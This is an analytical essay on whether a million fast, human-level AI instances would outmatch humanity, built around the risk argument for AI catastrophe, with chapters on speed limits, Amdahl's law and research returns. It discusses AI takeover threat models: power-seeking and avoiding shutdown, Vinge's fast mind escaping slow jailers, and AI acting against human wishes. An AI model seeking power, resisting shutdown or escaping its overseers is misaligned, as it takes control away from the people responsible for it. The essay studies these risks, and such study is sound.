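# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence in the argument for AI catastrophe

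## The risk argument and how capable its AI must be

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far more capable than any human being. In the best-known argument that AI could end in catastrophe, people build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it. But a population of AI systems might outmatch humanity by thinking faster or being far more numerous, even if no single system were smarter than the cleverest people.

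Here, "top-human-level AI" means a system that matches the best humans in every intellectual field and beats them in none, in a one-to-one comparison at human speed. If one million copies of such a system each thought 50 times as fast as a person, would they already be a superintelligence, or still a human-level technology?

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of human experts. But it adds that a system that only matched experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. The distinction matters for the risk argument, which many people dismiss because they find superintelligence far-fetched. Whether they are justified depends on how capable AI must be for the argument to hold.

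### Four premises

In plain terms the argument runs like this:

1. People build very capable AI.
2. The AI's aims differ from what people want.
3. People fail to correct it.
4. The AI is able to overpower humanity.

If all four hold, humanity stands to lose control of its own future, probably for good.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) estimates how likely six premises are to come true by 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones. The premises are that (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant AI; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) AI that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but the latter is still attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in these ways, and collectively cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity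 has permanently lost its power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

In this argument, an AI system has "aims" if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards some outcome. Differing aims could lead to a fight over power because power, such as more computing hardware or protection from being switched off, helps with almost any aim. A system that plans well enough therefore has a reason to seek it.

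Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about this second premise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls misaligned AI a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. He has a stake in the matter as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He is much less hesitant about premise 4. He thinks a "country" of AI geniuses in a datacenter would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. Whether he is right about premise 4 is worth knowing even for readers who find premise 2 more or less likely than he does.

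### With superintelligence and without it

In this argument, "very capable" means capable enough to make premise 4 true. Writers usually bring in superintelligence here to explain why the AI would win. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty to regulate AI, compares people facing a hostile superintelligence to insects on a freeway. Superintelligence also supports premise 3. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, let alone with more intelligence than the people containing it.

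In the superintelligence version of the argument, premise 1 is that people build AI far more capable than any human, and premise 4 then needs very little further support. Defenders often supply it by appealing to chimpanzees, whose fate is now in human hands because of human intelligence rather than strength. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in chimpanzees' hands.

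This version makes premise 1 harder to believe, because it requires that minds can greatly exceed ours and that engineers will manage to build one. They may not, since each gain in machine intelligence might be harder to achieve than the last until progress stops. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* concedes that this would prevent the insects-on-a-freeway scenario.

The capped version of the argument responds to such doubts. It supposes that AI never gets smarter than the best humans, and bases premise 4 on the speed and number of AIs instead. Its advantage is that someone who thinks intelligence tops out around Einstein's level, or who finds talk of godlike machines silly, can't reject the argument on those grounds. But premise 4 now needs separate support, because it can no longer rely on AI being vastly smarter than us.

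The doubts look fairly weak. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* finds no reason to treat human intelligence as a ceiling, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who asked how likely it was that AI would advance from amoeba to village idiot and then stop at genius. Carlsmith points to the brain's physical limits. Its cells fire at most some hundreds of times a second, it runs on about 20 watts, and it has to fit inside a skull. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least if one considers AI collectives as well as single systems.

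Programs passed the best human Go players years ago. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent work by AI systems, a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They expect the first AI with roughly human general ability to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because machine abilities are uneven across tasks. No real system is likely to be as even across tasks as top-human-level AI.

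None of this weakens the capped version, which assumes the cap only for the sake of argument. If real systems exceed the cap, premise 4 is easier to defend.

What does cause trouble is deciding what the cap applies to. Carlsmith's own threshold is a good illustration. He asks for AI that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion, and he says that this doesn't require superintelligence. He also allows the AI in question to consist of many smaller systems working together. Now put the million copies to the test. No single copy beats the best scientist at science, if you give both the same hours. The million together might beat any scientist who ever lived. Is that population under the cap or over it? Compare copy with person and it is under; compare the whole with a person and it may well be over. (Carlsmith,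 for what it's worth, is skeptical that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He sets his own on the low side, so that some systems that meet it may not be very threatening.)

### What the definitions leave open

The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that Vinge (1993) quotes in full in *Technological Singularity*. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition compares the machine with one person at a time and doesn't specify how it would compare with a university or with all of humanity.

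The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its current meaning. In his 2014 book of that name, he defined it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), addresses groups more directly. It requires an intellect that far outdoes the most brilliant people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The intellect could be built in any way, even as an ensemble of networked computers. But Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they aren't intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

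The million copies don't fit neatly into either case. They are an ensemble of networked computers organized much like a company, except that any one of them could chat with you.

In the 2014 book Bostrom went further and divided superintelligence into three forms, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarize:

- **Speed superintelligence** has the same abilities as a human mind but works much more quickly.
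- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, in many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the kind of thinking it can do.

The capped version looks odd against this list, because a cap on how smart each copy can be rules out quality superintelligence in any single copy but leaves speed and collective superintelligence possible. Whether those two deserve the name is disputed. Vinge was willing to call a merely fast mind superintelligent, though only as "weak superhumanity". Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, found it hard to see how speed alone makes a program more intelligent.

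### Copies, speed and chips

The reason to expect AIs by the million is that present systems can be copied. A trained AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. To use the model, a company loads the file onto computer chips and runs it. Each running copy, with its own task and memory, is called an instance. Both the file and an instance's memory can be copied without loss, so an operator can duplicate an instance that has already learned a job, or pause it and restart it later. Human expertise can't be copied this way, so every new physicist has to go through school.

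Training a model occupies a huge cluster of chips for a long time, but running one instance takes only a small fraction of that capacity. Once training ends, the same hardware can therefore run many instances at once. Amodei expects the resources used to train a "powerful AI" model to be enough to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, given the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027.

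A company might not use its cluster that way. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls the assumption "irregular" in scenarios where the goal is for AI to keep improving itself. The objection has some force because training the next model and running experiments also take chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used around 44% of it to run models.

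The same Epoch AI analysis shows how to convert a supply of chips into an equivalent number of human workers. OpenAI's GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for an eight-hour day gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output was equivalent to 80 million "digital workers". But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take a human an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens, which would make the same daily output equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This count covers only tasks that the model could already do. It will also have become outdated quickly, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a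 fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year.

A given stock of chips can do a roughly fixed amount of thinking per day, so running AI instances faster means running fewer of them. An operator who could run 50 million instances at human speed could instead run a million at 50 times human speed. In practice the tradeoff isn't exactly proportional, because an instance's speed often depends on how quickly the chips can move data in and out of memory as well as on how much arithmetic they can do.

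### The standard population

The running example, called the standard population, is the million copies from the beginning: one million top-human-level instances, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. These numbers match a forecast. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing capacity. Dean was describing AIs that he called superintelligent, whereas each instance in the standard population is only as capable as the best humans. The standard population is an illustration, not a forecast, and the exact figures do not matter. The speed multiple is itself approximate, since Dean equates it with 500 words a second, which would be nearly 80 times human speed by Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute for a human thinker.

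The arithmetic is short:

1,000,000 instances × 50 years of thinking each = 50 million years of thinking per calendar year.

That is about 137,000 years of thinking every day. Each instance does almost a year of thinking in a week, with no breaks for sleep or weekends. A full year has 8,760 hours and a human working year has about 2,000, so the total is more than 200 million working years of labor per calendar year, roughly a hundred times what the world's largest employer gets from its 2.1 million staff.

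Amodei's imaginary country has 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, which puts them over the cap. Suppose instead that they only matched the best living humans and thought at an ordinary pace, around the clock. They would then produce 50 million years of thought per calendar year, the same total as the standard population. But their thinking would come in 50 million separate strands of at most a year each, while the standard population produces a million strands of 50 years each. The two are equivalent only for work that can be divided among many thinkers. When every step has to wait for the one before, the longer strands help but the extra 49 million thinkers don't.

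## How much speed adds to a human-level mind

Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as "much faster" than a human intellect, meaning something like several powers of ten, though he trusts readers to interpret the phrase sensibly. An instance in the standard population runs at fifty times human speed, a little short of two powers of ten, so it is at the bottom edge of his definition or just under it.

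Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain that is accurate enough to behave much as the original would. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which he says that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That is roughly right, since eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years. Bostrom adds that, to the slower emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. This is an overestimate, since a cup falls from hand height in about half a second, which would seem like less than an hour and a half at 10,000 times human speed.

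The effects are less extreme at 50 times human speed. A mind that fast could read a ten-hour book in 12 minutes, and a teacup's half-second fall would seem to it to last 25 seconds. It could complete a five-year doctorate in a little over five weeks, if the research consisted entirely of thinking.

Vinge used a very fast mind to argue that people couldn't keep a superintelligence locked up. He described a person confined at home, with limited access to outside data, whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape within some years of the prisoner's own time. He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity", and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than added speed, just as speeding up a dog's mind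 would not make it a different kind of mind.

Vinge's story depends heavily on the prisoner thinking a million times faster than his guards. Many real prisoners have had decades to plan an escape and never managed it, but their guards had the same decades to improve security. Vinge's guards have almost no time to respond, because a year of the prisoner's planning takes 32 seconds of theirs. At 50 times human speed, a year of planning takes a week. If the guards leave at six in the evening and return at nine the next morning, the prisoner gets the equivalent of a month alone to plan. That is a big advantage, but the guards still have time to notice problems and discuss them. Any part of the plan that depends on events outside the cell also happens at the guards' pace.

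### Steps that have to come in order

The extra time would be useful for work whose steps must happen in order. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes the difference between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries to time for events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had finished discovering electricity. Work that needs serial causal depth is serial work, and adding thinkers can't shorten it.

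Brains have little serial depth. Neurons fire so slowly that anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, even if billions of cells take part in each step. Computers can perform far more steps in sequence. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would now be about a trillion remarks long. A 2013 processor performs a hundred times that many sequential operations in a day.

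An operation is much smaller than a remark, as Yudkowsky grants. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, his more recent book with Nate Soares, tries to allow for this. It compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Suppose a machine needed a thousand transistor operations for each small piece of work that a neuron does. Dividing a billion by a thousand, and then by a hundred, gives a factor of 10,000, the speed of Bostrom's slower emulation. This is a reason to think that much faster thought is physically possible, but not an estimate of how fast any actual AI thinks, which depends on how many operations its software needs for a thought.

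Yet earlier in the same paper, Yudkowsky remarks that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences", and that the species in charge of the planet isn't the one with the fastest neurons.

We can test that verdict against Yudkowsky's own history lesson. Suppose everything in an eleventh-century country, including its people, workshops and harvests, ran 50 times faster while its neighbors carried on as before. After twenty years the country would have had a thousand years of history, and might well have jets and transistors. Its inhabitants would still be ordinary people, no better at thinking than anybody across the border. Yudkowsky is right about the inhabitants, none of whom is a superintelligence, but their air force would still threaten the neighbors.

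The comparison overstates what speed can do in one way, because a whole civilization made those discoveries and a single fast scholar would have to make them all alone. It may also understate what speed can do. Yudkowsky guesses that the sixteen years of thinking between his younger self and his 2013 paper amounted to about twenty days of sequential thought. If the thinking in the history of science could be compressed to a similar degree, a fast mind wouldn't need the full thousand years. It would still need the harvests and the workshops, which in reality don't speed up with the thinker.

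### Faster than what?

In a 2012 paper, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, considered what happens when the surroundings speed up too. He imagined digital minds living in a simulated world. If a faster computer runs both the minds and their world at twice the speed, every clock inside also runs twice as fast, so a thought that used to take one tick still takes one tick. The minds notice no difference until they look out at the physical world, which, as Genewein and colleagues retell it, they may see slowing down.

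These minds don't seem to have become more intelligent. They solve the same puzzles in the same number of ticks, and they lose at chess to the same opponents. Speed makes a difference only relative to something that hasn't sped up, such as a deadline, a rival or a falling teacup. It is a ratio between a mind and something else, unlike the ability to understand calculus, which is a property of the mind itself. This is a decent reason to share Wilks's doubt that speed alone makes a program more intelligent.

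This is no reason for humanity to relax, because in the risk argument AI speeds up and people don't. Premise 4 compares AI with people, so the ratio between the two is what matters there. Genewein and colleagues give speed a similar supporting role in their definition of artificial superintelligence, where it is required but not sufficient. Their system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it has to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

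In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers stipulates that a mind that gets faster, with no other relevant change, has not become more intelligent. This lets him distinguish two kinds of runaway progress, Good's intelligence explosion and what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, in which machines get faster without getting smarter.

A speed explosion works like this. Human-level AIs design computer chips, and two years of design work, measured by the designers' own clock, double the speed of the chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on the new chips and think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

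2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After six doublings, which take a little over three years and eleven months, the AIs think 64 times as fast as people. The infinitely many remaining doublings would take about three more weeks. Chalmers says that physical limits would stop the process before then, but he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near those limits. He credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion don't logically require each other, but they can happen together: if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both increase without limit within the same four years.

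The speed explosion fits the capped version of the risk argument, since it could go on for as long as physics allowed without producing any AI smarter than the best humans. The weak point is the assumption that making faster chips only takes design work, when somebody also has to build the factories. Yudkowsky argued for a speed explosion when he was seventeen. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a key factor, and he pointed out that even new chip factories had hardly raised the serial speed of processors since 2004.

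### Waiting on the physical world

Chip factories are one example of the main objection to speed, which is that thinking is only part of most work. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. This slightly overstates the benefit of speed, because web pages would still take just as long to load, and a shipment of lab chemicals takes much longer to arrive than a web page.

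Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 about running programs on many processors, puts a number on the objection. Let p be the share of a job that consists of thinking, and s the factor by which thinking gets faster. The thinking then takes p/s of the original time and everything else takes as long as before, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-month project might consist of nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for results. A mind running at 50 times human speed would finish the thinking in five and a half days, but it would still have to wait a month for the results. The whole project would take about 36 days, so it would go 8.5 times as fast.

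| Share of the work that is thought | Speed-up with thought 50 times faster | Speed-up with thought 10,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 47.7 | 909 | 1,000 |

In the top row of the table, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the pace of work. When a tenth of the work is waiting, an AI at 50 times human speed already gets most of the benefit that any amount of speed could bring, so it is little reassurance that 50 is far below Bostrom's 10,000.

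*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same formula to hardware design. If writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that writes it 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast tool would raise that to 1.25. These figures are illustrative, and the paper adds that the result changes if AI also speeds up debugging and checking. A top-human-level instance would speed up the thinking in every stage, so the relevant p is the fraction of the whole job's time spent thinking.

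That share varies widely between fields. Yudkowsky puts particle physics and astronomy at one extreme. He says that if astronomers all thought twice as fast, they would mainly be more frustrated about telescope time. At the other extreme is theoretical mathematics, which was limited almost entirely by the researchers' own thinking when he was writing. He suspects that most fields are closer to mathematics, because most labs close at night, and they would keep their instruments running if those were the bottleneck.

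This evidence is clever, but it supports a smaller gain from speed than it may seem to. A lab that is open for 40 hours a week leaves its instruments idle for the other 128. If the instruments are busy throughout the working day, researchers who never slept could get 4.2 times as much use out of them. After that the instruments would be the bottleneck, and thinking 50 times faster would be no better than thinking five times faster.

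Amdahl's formula treats the waiting as fixed, but according to most replies to the objection, it can be shortened. One reply is that a fast thinker can choose experiments better. Suppose a ten-month project is half thought and half experiment. An AI that thinks at 50 times human speed would finish it in a little over five months, nearly all of it spent waiting. If the AI did ten times as much thinking as a person would, the thinking would take one month, and if that let it skip half the experiments, the whole project would take three and a half months. These numbers are invented, but when thinking is fast and experiments are slow, it is worth thinking much harder about which experiments to run. People stop planning when more planning would take longer than just trying the thing, and a fast mind can do much more planning before it reaches that point.

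Simulation can replace some experiments. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that if an AI could work out the shape of a protein by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely met that condition, but nanotechnology hasn't followed. Predicting structures removed one source of delay and left others. Simulations also take computing time, and thinking faster doesn't by itself make them run faster.

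A fast mind could also work on other problems while it waits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, under which extra capacity goes toward taking on more problems in the same period instead of finishing one sooner. A fast scientist could run dozens of experiments at once and attend to each as its results arrived. This would raise total output a lot, but it wouldn't help when one experiment depends on the result of another.

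*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* borrows a room from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*, in which two people can live through a year while one day passes outside. The essay suggests that people who doubt the value of speed are tacitly picturing something as restricted as this room, whereas an AI can send out requests and receive data the whole time it is thinking. Yudkowsky himself pictures a fast human civilization in a box with slow internet access, drawing every possible inference from the data it has and looking for the quickest way to get faster means of acting on the physical world. He jokes that an AI that took over the world in four days might complain of having waited twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive. That would require thinking nearly two million times as fast as a person. At 50 times human speed, four days would feel like 200, an annoying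 wait but one that human scientists already put up with.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and estimates that future AI could accelerate cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical ones by up to 25. The speedups in its examples of physical work vary widely. A robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. An automated workflow that handled 16 samples at a time ran 688 experiments in eight days, roughly 40 times the manual rate. A protein engineering project took six months, against a usual six to twelve, but much of the waiting was for logistics such as shipping rather than biology, and its developers thought that continuous operation could cut the time to one or two weeks.

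Speeding up the physical part of a job as well greatly increases the overall speed-up. If half of a job is thought and thought becomes 50 times faster, the whole job gets about 2 times faster. Doubling the speed of the physical half raises that to about 3.8 times, and making it 25 times faster raises the total to about 33 times.

Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that some biological delays can't be shortened at all, and that infrastructure, access to data and the need for human oversight may severely limit the gains. They consulted eight senior researchers, a small sample, who doubted that AI could greatly speed up designing and running experiments but thought a large speedup more plausible for writing and reviewing papers. Some of these limits apply less to a population of AIs acting against human wishes, which wouldn't wait for ethics approval or peer review, though it might have trouble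 getting to use a laboratory.

Software and mathematics involve much less waiting. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Running many instances can account for some of that, so these examples aren't a clean measure of speed, but they do show how little the physical world slows this kind of work. AI research is a partial exception, because testing an idea can mean training a model, which ties up chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this out of its model but acknowledges that a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back progress. Carlsmith counts both hacking and persuasion among the tasks that confer power, but persuasion involves more waiting,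 because people have to read and reply, whereas a hacker mostly waits for other computers.

### How fast current models work

Fifty times human speed seems plausible given the output speeds of present models. *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), in which MEO Advisors republishes measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Inception's Mercury 2 as the fastest model in June 2026, at 1,075 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced 358 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 222. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 8 tokens per second on average. On that basis, the three models think roughly 130, 43 and 27 times as fast as a person.

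Tokens per second is a poor measure of thinking speed, because a token isn't a fixed amount of thought. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software work that takes a person an hour. At 200 tokens per second, generating them would take between 8 and 83 minutes. So a model that appears to think 24 times as fast as a person might finish the job seven times as fast, or might take 23 minutes longer than the person.

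Models also differ in how many tokens they use to do the same work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents while using fewer tokens than any other agent in the index. A model that learned to do the same work with half the tokens would finish in half the time, even if it produced the same number of tokens per second. The tokens-per-second figure also depends on what the tester counts. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* divides output tokens by the total time of the request, including the wait before the first token. It separately measures the wait for the first token of the answer, since many models write out long reasoning first.

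Time per task is a better guide. The quickest models that Artificial Analysis lists are GPT-6 Luna, at 0.6 minutes per task, and GPT-6.1 Terra, at 1.1 minutes, both on settings that limit how much they reason. Neither is among the models it rates most intelligent, which are versions of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra running at high or maximum effort. These listings suggest a trade-off between speed and quality, and a top-human-level instance at 50 times human speed would need both.

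Expressing a system's speed as a multiple of human speed requires timing people on the same job. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected some comparisons of this kind, though the systems are now old. One program wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report needing 10 to 40 hours, which makes it 75 to 300 times as fast. Another took 5 minutes to do a genetic analysis for which two laboratories quoted 10 to 12 hours. A third completed computer-based research projects in about 8 hours instead of 7 to 14 weeks, which they count as a speed-up of 150 to 300 times. Part of that speed-up comes from the humans' time off, because the 7 to 14 weeks include nights and weekends. If the humans worked 40 hours a week, the program was 35 to 70 times as fast per hour of work.

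Measured speeds range from slightly slower than a person to a few hundred times faster, depending on the task, and 50 times is well inside that range. But even the longest of these tasks would take a person only about three months, whereas each instance in the standard population has to sustain a productive line of thought for 50 years of its own time in every calendar year.

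## How much numbers add to human-level minds

The standard population's two advantages over people are its speed and its million members. Collective superintelligence, the second of Bostrom's three forms, can come from numbers alone, even if no member is remarkable.

In the 2014 book, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology for communicating and coordinating but a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's caliber turns up once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has about 700,000 of them alive at once, along with vast numbers who are nearly as good. Bostrom expects new ideas to arrive there very quickly, and he counts its civilization as a collective superintelligence. The definition compares a group with whatever else exists at the time, so the standard can change. He notes that the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since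 the Pleistocene, so we might almost qualify by the standards of that age.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a collective can become stronger by adding members or by organizing its existing members better. MegaEarth only adds members. Writing and printing improve organization by letting the same number of people pool more of what they know. The standard population has fewer members than many cities, so its strength depends a lot on how well they work together.

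### One fast mind or many slow ones

Katja Grace, who wrote the *Superintelligence 5* notes, argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. A thousand people can share a job only if it can be divided into parts, so they can't match one person who thinks a thousand times as fast on work that must be done in sequence. They also lose time communicating, and each of them works no faster than before. The fast person can imitate the whole group by doing a bit of each member's work in turn.

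Grace also points out that companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, Target responds no faster than a single employee can. The company may have been very clever in placing that employee there with the right instructions, but it probably did that thinking over months or years.

One reply is that a group can contain people with different knowledge and approaches. Grace considers this and answers that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. Her answer is only half convincing, because a mind that thinks about a problem first as a chemist and then as a lawyer has to learn and remember both subjects. Speeding up a brain gives it more time to study but no more room to store what it learns, while a thousand specialists have a thousand brains' worth of room. Still, the argument from diversity is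 weaker for AI than for people, because a million copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits.

### Diminishing returns

Ten researchers rarely get ten times as much done as one. Two of them have the same idea in the same month, or one spends a year on something that a rival publishes first. The economist Charles Jones built this overlap into a model of economic growth in 1995. If N is the number of researchers, then, other things being equal,

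progress per year ∝ N^λ

where λ (lambda) normally lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. At λ = 0.5 progress grows with the square root of the headcount, so a million researchers make a thousand times as much progress as one.

If all N researchers think s times as fast, and their work is nothing but thinking, they do everything s times as fast. Progress is then proportional to s × N^λ, so increasing speed does not bring the diminishing returns that adding researchers does. A million thinkers at 50 times human speed do as much thinking in a year as 50 million at human speed, but by this formula they make 50^(1−λ) times as much progress.

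| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | A million researchers compared with one | A million at 50× speed compared with 50 million at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00× | 1,000,000× | 1× |
| 0.75 | 1.68× | 31,600× | 2.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 1,000× | 7.1× |
| 0.25 | 1.19× | 32× | 18.8× |

Comparing a million researchers with one is a little artificial, since the AIs would be competing with whole fields. Suppose 10,000 people work on some problem, and the standard population takes it up separately. It has 100 times as many researchers, and at λ = 0.5 that makes it 10 times as productive. Multiplying by 50 for speed gives 500 years of the field's progress in one year. If λ were 0, and the extra 990,000 instances were useless, the answer would still be 50 years. (Waiting for experiments would bring all these figures down.)

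MegaEarth's yearly progress also shrinks, from a million years of ours to a thousand at λ = 0.5 and only 32 at λ = 0.25. Even at the lowest of these rates, it would complete a century of our science in a little over three years.

### Crowded fields and harder problems

The best-known evidence on returns to research is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers. They found that doubling computer chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years.

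Growth has therefore not sped up in proportion to the large increase in researchers. But we can't infer λ from this, because the problems changed as the number of researchers grew. Jones's full model accounts for that change with a second factor, A^φ, where A is the stock of existing knowledge. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, φ (phi) is negative and each advance makes the next one harder.

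Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* argued at length over, in effect, which of the two factors is to blame. One blames organization, noting that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, while today's world has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as Mozart's did but not a thousand composers of his caliber. Using four lists of significant advances, this commenter found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, roughly matching the growth in the number of scientists, which amounts to λ = 0. The commenter's explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers, so they read what others already cite, and most new work goes unnoticed. If this is right, MegaEarth would make only as many important scientific advances as Earth until somebody reorganized it.

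The lists of great advances are weak evidence because anyone who compiles them will tend to pick a similar number from each era, even if some eras produced more. A list of the ten best films of each decade would likewise show no growth in cinema.

Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, attributes the decline to harder problems. The first experiment, which won a Nobel prize, involved putting a piece of graphene on a base and connecting a few wires. A few years later, getting a paper published required stacking several flawless layers without a short circuit, wiring them, and then destroying the base underneath. The same commenter argues that if extra scientists added nothing, we could cut science back to its size in the 1700s and lose no progress, which seems very dubious. Reading the chip figures as λ = 0 has the same flaw, since it implies the industry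 could have dismissed 17 of every 18 researchers without slowing progress. Harder problems must therefore explain a good part of the decline.

Yudkowsky also thinks human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade is worth far more than extra people. His evidence is that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew vastly. He admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance.

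How much AIs would gain from numbers depends on why people gain so little. Problems may get harder about as fast as fields add people, or discoveries may build on each other in such a long chain that most newcomers have nothing useful to do. In either case, Yudkowsky says, AIs spreading onto more hardware would gain little more from numbers than people do. But he also considers explanations peculiar to humans. Old scientists may refuse to change their minds, so that a field has to wait for them to retire. Or an organization may have room for only one to five "heroes", after which everyone else instinctively doesn't bother. He proposed this theory to explain why a ten-person startup can seem as innovative as a company of ten thousand, though he doesn't find it overwhelmingly plausible. If explanations of this sort are right, copies of an AI could do much better than people, because they needn't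 share these failings.

### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky's most concrete example is a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people contributed to the team at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with the majority deciding. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and a fifth master advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put in so much effort in his life.

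Numbers clearly helped, because the World Team played far better than its best individual members, but it still lost. Yudkowsky notes that 5,000 brains with a total of about 10^18 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, failed to beat Kasparov's brain with 10^14. He attributes much of this to people being unable to copy either skill or states of mind. Most of the 5,000 were too weak to contribute much, and nobody could turn them into masters. A player who had studied a position couldn't copy that understanding to a hundred others, have each explore a different variation, and then merge what they found, so the players had to argue about it in words.

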